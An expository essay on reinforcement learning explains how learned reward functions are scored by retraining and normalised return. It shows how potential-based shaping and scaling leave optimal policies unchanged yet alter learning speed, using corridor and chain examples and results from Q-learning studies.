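# How reward shaping and ease of learning distort normalised-return comparisons of learned reward functions

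## How learned rewards are scored, and when two rewards are equivalent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after every action, and the rule that produces it, the reward function, determines what the agent learns to do. For chess the rule is easy to write, since the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. For tidying a kitchen or answering a question helpfully, nobody knows how to write a rule that an agent could not satisfy in some unwelcome way. Researchers therefore often infer the reward function from data, such as people's choices between pairs of behaviours or demonstrations by someone who already does the task well. A reward function inferred this way is called a learned reward.

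Researchers usually evaluate a learned reward by experiment. They choose a task whose correct reward function, the ground-truth reward, they already know, and they withhold it from the learning method. They fit a learned reward, train a new agent on it, and measure how much ground-truth reward the agent collects. They then rescale this measurement so that a poor agent scores 0 and a good one scores 1, and call the result the normalised return.

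An agent may score low on ground-truth reward either because the learned reward favours the wrong behaviour, or because it favours the right behaviour but the training algorithm did not find that behaviour in the time available. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes the resulting mistakes as false negatives, where a correct reward looks bad because training failed, and false positives, where a wrong reward looks fine because its faults do not show in the test environment. Telling these cases apart requires knowing exactly what the score measures and when two reward functions that look different set the same task.

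### A robot in a corridor

In a simple example, a robot starts in cell 0 of a corridor of four cells, numbered 0 to 3, with a charging dock in cell 3. The cells are the states. In each state the robot has two actions, left and right. Right moves it one cell towards the dock, and left moves it one cell back, except in cell 0, where left leaves it in place. Each step is a transition. In most tasks transitions involve chance, and a transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s.

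The ground-truth reward R(s, a, s′) is 1 for the step into the dock and 0 for every other step. The episode, meaning one run of the task, ends at the dock. Rewards that arrive later count for less: each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. The return of an episode is the discounted sum

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

With γ = 0.9, a robot that heads straight for the dock collects its single point on the third step, so its return is 0.9² = 0.81.

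A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and J(π) is its average return over the randomness in the policy, the transitions and the starting state. In the corridor, the policy "always right" has J = 0.81. No policy has a higher J, so it is optimal. A policy that chooses left or right with equal probability in every cell still reaches the dock eventually, and has J = 0.43. One that goes right with probability 0.8 has J = 0.71. "Always left" never reaches the dock and has J = 0.

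A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a task in this field, consists of states, actions, a transition function, a starting distribution, a discount factor and a reward function. Below, "environment" means all of these except the reward function.

### Retraining evaluation

One way to evaluate a learned reward is to train a policy on it and examine what the policy does. Gleave and colleagues call this the "rollout method" and trace it back to the earliest work on learning rewards from demonstrations. In its strictest form, retraining evaluation, the researcher freezes the learned reward, trains a new policy on it, and measures that policy's return under the ground-truth reward.

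Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) give a clear example in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*. Their method fits a reward to ratings of whole runs, such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". To test it on three simulated control tasks, they first trained an agent on the ground-truth reward with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for tasks with continuous movements, and stored its runs from throughout training. They sorted the runs into rating classes by ground-truth return, drew equally many from each class, and fitted a reward model to the ratings. They then froze the model and trained a new SAC agent on the learned reward, in a copy of the environment with an unseen random seed, while tracking the agent's ground-truth return. They repeated the process for five seeds.

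Kharyal and colleagues report that in every task their rewards led to "either statistically faster SAC learning or higher final returns" than the rewards of an older rating-based method. By this standard, a reward that brings the agent to the same final return sooner counts as better. It may well be better for somebody who has to pay for the training, but faster learning is not evidence that the reward describes the task more faithfully. They also remark in a footnote that reward evaluation "is not well defined in the literature".

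Training a fresh policy on a learned reward is a better test of that reward than using the policy many methods learn alongside it, which can perform badly even when the reward is usable. *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) compares methods that infer rewards from ships' routes through the Arctic. One method's own policy reached only 4.2% of the destinations held back for testing, while a policy that moves at random reached 8.9%. A new agent trained from scratch on the same method's frozen reward reached 59.2%.

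Retraining does not remove the dependence on a training process, though. It replaces one process by another, which the researcher has to specify. Write A for the training algorithm and B for the training budget, the fixed number of environment steps or updates allowed. The policy that goes to the test is then

π̂ = A(R̂, B, starting policy, random seed),

where R̂ is the learned reward, and the raw score is J(π̂). Papers fill in the slots differently. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) retrains with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another widely used algorithm, or with DQN, which learns to predict the value of each action. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) trains with SAC, averages the return over 100 test episodes, and separately counts the environment steps needed to reach 90% of expert performance. That second measurement at least keeps speed in a column of its own.

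Reported returns also depend on when they are measured. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), which learns from human preferences, runs ten test episodes after every five passes of training, smooths the results over the last eight tests, averages over eight seeds and reports the highest point of the resulting curve. An agent that peaks early and then deteriorates will therefore score higher than it would if the paper reported the final return.

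The average ground-truth return of all the policies that are optimal for a learned reward doesn't depend on any algorithm. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) defines this score but doesn't use it, because training any policy took substantial resources in its environments, and the long tasks and continuous states made an optimal policy intractable to derive. Researchers would prefer this score but can rarely compute it, so most use J(π̂) instead.

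### From return to a score

Raw returns are hard to interpret without a zero point, the return of a policy that has learned nothing. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), policies trained on one kind of learned reward earned a mean return of −23.26 on Reacher, a simulated robot arm, against −30.58 for a rival kind and −3.46 for policies trained on the ground-truth reward. These figures alone don't show whether −23.26 is a good result. Dividing by −3.46 does not help, because it gives the worse learned reward the higher score, 8.8 against 6.7.

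The normalised return supplies one. It takes a baseline policy and a reference policy and computes

(J(trained) − J(baseline)) / (J(reference) − J(baseline)).

The baseline scores 0 and the reference scores 1. In the corridor, with the coin-flipping policy as baseline and "always right" as reference, a robot that goes right with probability 0.8 scores (0.71 − 0.43) / (0.81 − 0.43), which is 0.74. "Always left" scores −1.12, because it does worse than chance. Some papers clip such values. *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robotics paper that uses no learned rewards, clips the fraction to between 0 and 1 before multiplying by 1000. Clipping does little harm there, but with learned rewards it would make a reward that leaves the agent at chance look the same as the much more alarming case of a reward that makes it do worse than chance.

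Almost everyone takes a uniformly random policy as the baseline. The reference varies a good deal more.

An optimal policy is the cleanest choice for the top of the scale where someone can compute it, which is possible on a small grid but not for a simulated humanoid. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, learned rewards from people's preferences between short drives of a delivery vehicle on a grid. They scored the resulting policies with the formula above, with the random policy at 0 and the optimal policy at 1, and called anything above 0.9 near-optimal. Because the grid is small, they could find an approximately optimal policy for each learned reward without trial-and-error training, using value iteration, which calculates the value of every state from the known transitions. A low score therefore reflects a problem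 with the learned reward rather than a failure of training.

The usual substitute is an expert, which in this literature is seldom a person. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback in ten environments and, for one of its analyses, divided the retrained agents' returns by those of experts, which were PPO and SAC agents trained on the ground-truth reward. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses the reward of a PPO expert to set the scale. The expert's return therefore depends on the algorithm, its settings and the amount of training.

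The reference can be a policy trained on the ground-truth reward with the same algorithm and budget as the policy under test. The score then measures how well the learned reward works for training compared with the ground-truth reward. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) uses nearly the same scale, with ordinary trained agents at 1, though it studies resistance to disturbed actions and learns no rewards. Papers on learned rewards more often report the comparison without normalising. Kharyal and colleagues plot the learning curve of an agent trained on the environment's own reward alongside the others, and *GRACE* (2025), which uses a language model to recover rewards from demonstrations, includes a results column for PPO trained on the ground-truth reward.

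Finally, some papers take the reference from a published list. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses random and "optimal" scores from earlier work, with 1000 as the optimum for the DeepMind Control tasks it lists. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* uses scaling constants that come with each environment.

The returns in *GRACE* and the fixed scores in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* cover four of the same simulated bodies, so we can calculate how much the choice of reference matters. The table below scores agents trained on one set of learned rewards, those recovered with the language model GPT-4o, against a different reference each time, with the listed random scores as the baseline for both.

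| Task | Return on learned reward | PPO on ground truth | Listed "optimal" | Score, PPO as reference | Score, list as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2143 | 2212 | 3226 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| Walker | 2072 | 2675 | 3946 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Ant | 5707 | 6239 | 3942 | 0.92 | 1.44 |
| Humanoid | 5809 | 6455 | 5165 | 0.90 | 1.13 |

The two papers may have used different versions of the tasks, so the last column only illustrates the arithmetic and doesn't evaluate the method. Still, the same four policies all look decent in one column and very uneven in the other, so a normalised return means little without its reference policy. Hopper, for example, goes from the best result to the second worst. On Ant, an ordinary PPO agent beats the listed optimum by more than half, so the listed value was not optimal.

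### Rewards that look different and set the same task

A reward like the corridor's gives the robot no guidance until it happens upon the dock, so designers may want to add hints, but these can encourage the wrong behaviour. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper of the same name by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, describes a toy bicycle that loses 1 point for every move and wins 100 at the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction, a move forward earns 2 and a move back still loses 1. Without discounting, riding back and forth forever then earns more than reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm reported a real case in 1998. They rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards its goal without punishing it for driving away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

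The cure is to take back on the return journey exactly what the outward journey paid. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to each transition the term

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the bicycle's road and no discounting, potential shaping adds 3 to the reward for a move forward and subtracts 3 for a move back. These changes cancel over a round trip, so its total reward is −2, the same as without shaping.

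Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number does not change the task either. Gleave and colleagues combine the two operations and define rewards R and R′ as equivalent when there are a number λ > 0 and a bounded function Φ such that, for all states and actions,

R′(s, a, s′) = λR(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The relation runs both ways, since one recovers R from R′ by scaling with 1/λ and shaping with −Φ/λ.

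Why do equivalent rewards set the same task? Follow one trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, … for n steps and add up the discounted shaping terms:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against −γΦ(s₁) from the next one, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on down the line. Such a sum telescopes, and all that survives is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). As n grows, γⁿ shrinks to nothing while Φ stays bounded, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. The return of the trajectory under R′ is therefore λ times its return under R, minus Φ(s₀). Averaging over trajectories gives

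J′(π) = λJ(π) − E[Φ(s₀)].

The last term depends on where episodes start, not on the policy, so for any two policies J′(π₁) − J′(π₂) is λ times J(π₁) − J(π₂). Since λ is positive, the transformation preserves the whole order of policies and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, not just the optimal policy. Klassen notes a version of the result that holds for each state. With λ = 1, the expected return of any policy from state s drops by exactly Φ(s), so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

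The corridor illustrates this identity. Suppose the potential of each cell is the best return obtainable from it: 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for cells 0, 1 and 2, and 0 for the dock. Under the shaped reward, every step to the right then gives exactly 0, including the step into the dock, and every step to the left gives a negative reward: −0.081 in cell 0, −0.171 in cell 1 and −0.19 in cell 2. This looks like a different reward, because the original rewarded reaching the dock and the shaped one only penalises steps to the left. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019) prove in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* that, in general, this choice of potential gives optimal actions an expected reward of zero and all other actions less than zero.

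| Policy in the corridor | J, original reward | J′, shaped reward | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.81 | 0 | 1 |
| Right with probability 0.8 | 0.71 | −0.10 | 0.74 |
| Left or right at random | 0.43 | −0.38 | 0 |
| Always left | 0 | −0.81 | −1.12 |

Every entry in the J′ column is the entry in the J column minus 0.81. The normalised return comes out the same from either column, and the formula makes this inevitable: the constant cancels in both differences, and λ cancels in the fraction. (A plain ratio to the reference has no such protection. It gives 0.88 for the second policy under the original reward and a division by zero under the shaped one.)

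So if researchers replaced the ground-truth reward with an equivalent one, every fixed policy would keep the same normalised score. Shaping in a learned reward can change a normalised return only by changing the policy that training produces.

The identity holds only if γⁿΦ(sₙ) vanishes, a condition that is easy to violate in code because the term remains when an episode stops after n steps. Giving every state that ends an episode a potential of zero, as the dock has above, removes the term. Adding a constant c to every reward is harmless in an endless discounted task, because it amounts to shaping with the constant potential c/(γ − 1), but it can change which behaviour is best when episodes can end. If the corridor robot receives an extra 0.2 per step until the episode ends, going straight to the dock gives a return of 1.35, so the robot does better by never arriving, which gives 0.2/(1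 − 0.9) = 2.

### What the converse covers

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, which later papers often compress. Zou and colleagues, for instance, state that the potential form is "necessary and sufficient" for a guarantee that the optimal policy survives. The form is necessary only for a guarantee that covers every reward function and transition function. As Gleave and colleagues put the result, if an added term is not potential shaping, then there is some reward function and some transition function for which no policy is optimal both before and after the addition.

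The theorem still allows other additions to be harmless in some cases. Suppose the robot in the corridor gets an extra 0.5 for entering the dock. This term is not potential shaping, because the dock's potential has to be zero and no choice of Φ then yields the term. It does no harm, though, because it only raises the robot's reward for docking from 1 to 1.5. But if the original reward for docking were −0.2, the best policies would be those that never docked, and the same term would raise that reward to 0.3 and make going directly to the dock the best policy. Potential shaping is the only kind of addition that is safe when neither the reward nor the dynamics is known, as is normally the case with a learned reward.

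### Three kinds of agreement

Calling two rewards "the same" can mean any of three relations between them, and retraining evaluation is sensitive to only the weakest.

The weakest form of equivalence is for two rewards to share optimal policies in one environment. Gleave and colleagues give an example of how little this guarantees. An agent can reach states A, B and C, and the user prefers A to B and B to C. The learned reward ranks A first but C above B. The agent goes to A and earns a perfect score. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

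Two rewards agree more closely when they rank all policies in an environment in the same order, from best to worst. In *STARC*, a paper on measuring differences between rewards, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) quote an exact condition for finite environments with discounting. Two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if the first can be turned into the second by potential shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes while keeping the action's expected reward fixed. In the corridor, it allows any reward for a jump from cell 0 straight to the dock, because that jump has probability zero. One learned reward could assign the jump +100 and another −100, and the difference would not affect any policy's return. If the robot were given a motor that could make the jump, the two rewards would disagree sharply.

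A further requirement is that two rewards have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor, whatever the transitions and starting states. Equivalent rewards meet this requirement because the telescoping argument doesn't use the transition function. Equivalence excludes S′-redistribution because whether a redistribution keeps the expected reward fixed depends on the transition probabilities, which vary between environments.

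Gleave and colleagues illustrate the relations with four reward functions on a 3×3 grid, where an agent moves between neighbouring cells and γ is 0.99. Two of the rewards, Sparse and Dense, are equivalent because Dense is Sparse after rescaling and shaping, although they look unrelated when drawn as heat maps. They therefore have the same optimal policies, whether or not the agent always moves in the direction it chooses.

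The other two, Path and Cliff, are the opposite case. They have the same optimal policy when moves are deterministic, but not when the floor is slippery and the agent sometimes slides in a direction it did not choose. Under Cliff, a slip from the middle row can then land the agent in a cell with a penalty of 4 points, so the optimal policy takes the top row instead, accepting a penalty of 1 to stay clear of the edge.

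Path and Cliff also order some policies differently on the dry floor. Rewards on this grid depend only on the two cells that a move connects, so a slip earns the same reward as a deliberate move between those cells. If Path and Cliff ordered every policy the same way on the dry floor, where moves are deterministic, then by the condition Skalse and colleagues quote, they would match on all of these moves up to shaping and scaling. They would then still share their optimal policies on the slippery floor, but their optimal policies there differ.

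Suppose the ground-truth reward is Path and a method has learned Cliff. An evaluator who retrains on the deterministic grid with an algorithm that finds the optimum will record a normalised return of 1 and miss the error. Now suppose the ground truth is Sparse and the method has learned Dense, which is equivalent to Sparse and so contains no error. A perfect optimiser would again give a normalised return of 1, but an algorithm with a limited budget might not, because it can learn faster from one equivalent reward than from another.

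## Why equivalent rewards are learned at different speeds

Shaping and positive scaling preserve the optimal policies, but not the time a learner needs to find one. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) describes the invariance theorem as "a fixed-point statement, not a convergence-rate statement". Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reports that theory has established when a solution to the shaped task also solves the original one, but that there are only limited results, for particular constructions, on when the shaped task is easier.

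Most of those results concern Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. When a step from s to s′ earns the reward r, the algorithm moves the entry a fraction α of the way towards a new target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. A greedy agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, and an ε-greedy agent does so except for a fraction ε of steps, when it acts at random. The table also needs starting values, usually zero. This looks like a detail of the code, but it largely decides how fast a given reward works.

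### Sixty states in a row

*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) uses a longer version of the robot's corridor, with 60 states in a row, the start at the left end, the goal at the right end and γ = 0.95. The agent can move left or right. It collects a state's reward when it takes a step from that state, and it collects the goal's reward on a last step that ends the episode.

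They compare two ways of setting the task. The goal reward pays 1 in the goal and 0 everywhere else. The step penalty pays 0 in the goal and −1 everywhere else. These two rewards are equivalent. To see this, multiply the goal reward by 20, give all 60 states a potential of 20, and give the end of the episode a potential of 0. An ordinary step then earns

20 × 0 + 0.95 × 20 − 20 = −1,

and the last step, from the goal, earns

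20 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 − 20 = 0,

which is the step penalty. The number 20 is 1/(1 − γ), the constant potential that amounts to subtracting 1 from every reward. (If the last step costs 1 as well, the same potential works with 19 times the goal reward.)

So every policy has the same normalised return under both rewards, but in Sowerby and colleagues' experiment, Q-learning settled on the right actions sooner with the penalty.

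The agent learns slowly from the goal reward for two reasons. Before it first reaches the goal, every reward is 0, so with zero starting values every target is 0, the table never changes, and all actions stay tied. An agent that breaks ties at random therefore moves randomly, and from the left end of the chain it takes 59 × 60 = 3,540 steps on average to reach the goal 59 steps away.

Even then the agent has learned about only one state. Each update looks one step ahead, so in the next episode the agent learns that the goal's neighbour is valuable, in the following one the neighbour's neighbour, and so on. In every episode it has to wander at random until it reaches a state it has already learned about. The expected lengths of these walks add up to about 77,000 steps before a greedy agent goes right from the start state.

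The chain is a mild case, because moving left sets the agent back only one cell. If moving left sent the agent back to the start, it would need 59 moves to the right in a row. An agent choosing at random would then need 2⁶⁰ − 2 steps on average, which is more than a billion billion.

Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, studied deterministic tasks with a goal, where earlier work had concluded that learning from scratch often takes exponential time. They proved that a small change to the reward or to the starting values is enough to prevent this. As Sowerby and colleagues summarise the result, the number of steps needed by a learner with zero starting values can grow exponentially with the number of states under the goal reward, but under the step penalty it grows no faster than the number of actions times the square of the number of states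 (O(|A||S|²)).

A companion paper, Koenig and Simmons's *Exploration with and without a Map*, gives the bound as O(n³) for n states, since a state can have up to n actions with different results. It also shows that no algorithm can improve on this bound in general if it starts without knowing what the actions do. In the worst case, the agent has about n² actions to try and must go back through about n familiar states between one new action and the next. The bound assumes that every state can be reached from every other. It counts the steps until the agent first reaches a goal, and learning the best route can take longer.

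In the four-cell corridor, a penalty on every step makes a greedy robot search in an orderly way. Suppose the robot has α = 1, γ = 0.9 and zero starting values, and goes left whenever two actions tie. Under the original reward, which is given only at the dock, it bumps into the left wall forever. With a penalty of 1 per step, the first bump lowers the estimate for "left" in cell 0 to −1, while "right" is still at 0, so the robot goes right. In cell 1 it tries left, lowers that estimate too, and soon returns to try right. It reaches the dock on the ninth step, even though it goes left at every tie.

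Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, saw the same behaviour on larger grids with obstacles, where every step was penalised. On one grid, a purely greedy learner found the correct value of the starting state in 0.17 seconds, compared with 1.28 seconds for a learner that acted at random. But on an open grid with a distant goal, the greedy learner took longer than the random one to find the goal for the first time, so a step penalty protects against exponential search without making every search faster.

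### Shaping works like a change of starting values

Koenig and Simmons offered two remedies for slow learning, which were to change the reward or to change the starting Q-values. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that adding potential-based shaping to the reward is equivalent to a particular change in the starting Q-values.

Give one learner the shaped reward and the starting values Q₀(s, a). Give a second learner the unshaped reward and the starting values Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s), and let both learn from the same sequence of steps. At the beginning, every entry in the second table exceeds the corresponding entry in the first by Φ(s). Suppose this is still true at some later step. The bracket in the update rule is then, for the learner with the shaped reward,

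r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

and for the learner with the unshaped reward

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

Since Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, it can be moved outside the maximum, which makes the two expressions equal. Both tables therefore change by the same amount, and the difference between them stays at Φ(s). That difference is the same for every action in a state, so the gaps between action values are the same in both tables, and both learners choose each action with the same probability.

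On the chain, a learner on the step penalty with starting values of 0 therefore behaves like a learner on 20 times the goal reward with starting values of 20. Dividing the rewards and values by 20 doesn't change the behaviour of a greedy or ε-greedy agent, so the learner also behaves like one on the plain goal reward with starting values of 1. Only the goal is worth 1, and the state at the left end is worth 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.048. The penalty thus makes the learner optimistic. Each action it tries turns out worse than its value in the table, so the learner moves on to actions it has not tried.

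Starting all values at zero is optimistic under the penalty, because the true values outside the goal are all negative, and pessimistic under the goal reward, because they are positive. Wiewiora notes that pessimistic starting values can make learning time exponential, whereas optimistic ones keep the time to find a goal polynomial in deterministic environments.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) gives a rule that covers all these cases. When every entry in a Q-table starts at Q_init, the first update raises an entry if the reward is above (1 − γ)Q_init and lowers it if the reward is below. If Q_init is zero, only the sign of the reward matters. A greedy learner then tries another action after a negative reward, has no preference after a reward of zero, and repeats the same action after a positive reward. Adding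 a positive constant to every reward can therefore keep the learner repeating the first action it tried.

The theorem holds only if the learner keeps a separate entry for each state and action and chooses actions by the differences between their values. Greedy, ε-greedy and softmax agents all choose this way (softmax picks actions with higher estimated values with higher probability). The potential must also stay fixed. Müller and Kudenko note that if it changes during training, the optimal policy stays the same, but shaping no longer matches a change in starting values.

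*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls such conditions "unrealistically strict". Wiewiora left the case of continuous states open. A neural network has no separate entry for each state, so changing one estimate shifts many others. One experiment suggests that shaping and optimism can have separate effects when neural networks are used. *SLOPE* (2026) adds potential shaping and a training objective tilted slightly towards high value estimates to the existing method MoDem, and tests each addition alone on two simulated robot tasks with sparse rewards. Shaping alone substantially improved performance on both tasks. Adding the tilted objective to shaping raised final performance on the peg-insertion task and mainly sped up learning on the pick-and-place task.

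### Action gap, lookahead and scale

Sowerby and colleagues explain differences in learning speed with two other quantities. One is the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the second best. If the gap is small, a small error in the value estimates can make the wrong action look better.

On the chain, the gap is smallest at the left end, where moving left leaves the agent in place. Under the goal reward, a state d steps from the goal is worth 0.95ᵈ, so moving right from the left end is worth 0.95⁵⁹ and moving left is worth 0.95⁶⁰. The gap is 0.05 × 0.95⁵⁹, or 0.0024. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action in a state, so it cannot change the gap, but the step penalty's scale factor of 20 raises it to 0.95⁵⁹, or 0.0485. Sowerby and colleagues report these gaps for the two rewards. They also test a "combo" reward, with 1 in the goal and −1 elsewhere,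 which equals 21 times the goal reward plus the same shaping and has a gap of 0.0509.

Their other quantity, the subjective discount, measures how far ahead a learner has to look. It is the smallest discount factor such that the desired policy is optimal at that value and at every value up to the environment's own γ. A low subjective discount means that even a short-sighted agent would choose correctly. In practice they also require an action gap of at least 0.01. For the step penalty, the smallest gap at a discount factor g is g⁵⁹, which falls to 0.01 at g = 0.9249, the figure they give. The figure for the combo reward is 0.9238. The goal reward fails the requirement because its gap is already below 0.01 at a discount factor of 0.95.

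Both measures correctly predict that the goal reward will be the slowest of the three, but on the chain, the difference in speed between the goal reward and the penalty comes from optimism, not from what either measure captures. Multiplying the goal reward by 20, without any shaping, gives it a gap of 0.0485, the same as the penalty's, and a subjective discount of about 0.917, slightly better than the penalty's. Yet a greedy learner with zero starting values learns no faster. Its rewards are still zero until it finds the goal, and afterwards every entry in its table is 20 times larger, so it makes the same choices as before. Sowerby and colleagues avoid this case by restricting rewards to between −1 and 1.

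Scale matters when some part of the algorithm has a fixed size that doesn't grow with the rewards. Nonzero starting values are one example: a starting value of 1 is optimistic if the goal pays 1 and pessimistic if it pays 20. The randomness of a softmax agent is another, as is the bonus that SAC pays for varied behaviour when its weight is fixed. A neural network also starts with random outputs, and if these are off by 0.01, they hide a gap of 0.0024 but not one of 0.0485. (In the training of language models, the spread of a reward model's scores, its reward variance, has a comparable effect on speed.)

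To see how much learning speed can vary among rewards with the same optimal policy, Sowerby and colleagues ran a random search on a small textbook grid with a goal and a lava pit. The agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. They drew about 10 million reward functions, giving each state a random reward between −1 and 1, and found 5,000 under which the desired policy was optimal. They then ran Q-learning for 10,000 steps on each and counted the steps at which the learner's preferred action was correct. The counts varied widely. Rewards with low subjective discounts reliably led to fast learning, although the relationship was not perfect.

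The search shows that the optimal policy alone doesn't determine the speed of learning. But these 5,000 rewards may not all be equivalent, so the search doesn't show how much of the spread in learning speed would remain among equivalent rewards.

The same caution applies to their experiments with subgoals. They placed a subgoal at every third state of the chain. When every subgoal had a reward of −0.7 and the other states had −1, the agent learned more slowly than with the combo reward, which has no subgoals. When the subgoal rewards rose towards the goal, it learned faster. They also tested reward functions that gave every state its own reward. One, designed to have a large gap and a low subjective discount, worked well, and another with a gap close to zero did much worse.

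None of these rewards is equivalent to the goal reward. On this chain a state's reward is the same whether the agent goes left or right, so a shaping term must also be the same in both directions. The potentials on either side of each state must therefore be equal. At the left end, moving left leaves the agent in place, so the first two potentials must also be equal, which makes all 60 the same. The only equivalent rewards of this type therefore give one fixed amount in all states except the goal. The subgoal experiments are evidence that frequent rewards can hurt if their sizes are badly chosen, but not evidence about shaping.

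### A perfect potential and a rough one

Shaping can do much more when the reward may depend on the state a step leads to. Using V*(s), the best return obtainable from each state, as the potential gives optimal actions an expected reward of zero and all other actions a negative one, as it did in the four-cell corridor. Zou and colleagues point out that an agent can then judge an action without considering later rewards. The optimal value of every state is now V*(s) − V*(s) = 0, so the value of an action is its expected immediate reward, and an agent with a discount factor of zero would solve the task.

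On the 60-state chain, a greedy learner with zero starting values would now take each wrong action at most once. Even if it broke every tie the wrong way, it would reach the goal in 176 steps and go straight there in the next episode. The action gaps are the same as under the goal reward, so all the improvement comes from the shorter lookahead and the better-directed search.

Shaping a reward with V* is difficult because finding V* requires solving the task. Some methods that learn rewards from human preferences still unintentionally produce something close to this shaped reward, because they recover the advantage function, which gives the value of each action relative to the best one.

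Even with the perfect potential, learning speed depends on the initial Q-values. Müller and Kudenko tested several initial values with this potential on a 25×25 grid. Q-learning converged quickly from zero but failed to converge within 100,000 steps from either +1 or −1. At +1, every action turns out worse than its initial value, so the learner has to try all of them, perhaps many times. At −1, a wrong action with a small penalty turns out better than its initial value, so the learner repeats it. The best initial value was slightly pessimistic. The paper prints it as 0.01, but its argument requires a number just below zero.

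*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) proves a result for potentials that are only roughly right. Its algorithm, UCBVI-Shaped, estimates the transition probabilities from experience, adds a bonus to actions it has rarely tried, and plans with the result. It also receives a rough guess Ṽ of the value of each state and a factor β ≥ 1 such that V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) for every state. It makes the bonus proportional to Ṽ and caps its own estimate of a state's value at βṼ(s).

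The cap lets the learner ignore parts of the environment. Suppose the best return from a junction is 0.5, and the left branch leads to a state with a guessed value of 0.1. With β = 1.5, the left branch can be worth at most 0.15, so after enough visits the learner stops going there and never explores the states reachable only through that branch. With β = 10, the cap is 1, so the guess doesn't help the learner rule out the left branch.

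Gupta and colleagues bound the total return that the learner loses, compared with an optimal policy, over T episodes of H steps. Leaving out logarithms and a second term that grows only logarithmically with T, the bound is proportional to

H · βṼmax · √(N · |A| · T),

where Ṽmax is the largest guessed value and N is the number of states that the guess cannot rule out. The standard bound has H² in place of H · βṼmax and counts every state. The saving can be large. In a maze that pays a single point at the exit, no state is worth more than 1, however long the episodes are.

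Besides the condition on Ṽ, the theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and a finite set of states, each reachable at only one time step. The algorithm is also given the reward function in advance. It uses the guess only in the bonus and the cap, and never adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. The theorem therefore shows how much a rough potential can help an algorithm designed to use it, but gives no guarantee for an ordinary algorithm trained on a shaped reward.

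In simulations, the guess helped a great deal in a double corridor, where the agent starts in the middle and half of the maze is irrelevant, but much less in a single corridor, where there was little to rule out. Values of β such as 1.2 and 1.5 made little difference, but very large values slowed learning, especially in corridors with only a few paths to the goal.

### How a sensible potential can slow learning

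A potential that points away from the goal will mislead a learner for a while. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* warns that a bad potential "can slow learning arbitrarily". Less obviously, a potential can rank all states correctly and still do harm.

Suppose the potential is minus the number of steps to the goal, with γ = 0.95. States nearer the goal correctly have higher potential. From a state 100 steps away, a step towards the goal earns 0.95 × (−99) + 100 = 5.95, but a step away from it also earns a positive reward, 0.95 × (−101) + 100 = 4.05. By the rule for first updates, a greedy learner with zero starting values will repeat whichever step it takes first. This happens in every state more than 19 steps from the goal. By Wiewiora's theorem, the potential is equivalent to an extremely pessimistic starting value of −100 in the state 100 steps away, whose true value is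 slightly above zero.

*Improving Exploration in Reinforcement Learning through Domain Knowledge and Parameter Analysis* (Grześ, 2010) compared positive and negative potentials on several tasks. On a 128-state chain with a reward at the goal and γ = 0.95, the learner with the negative potential did not converge.

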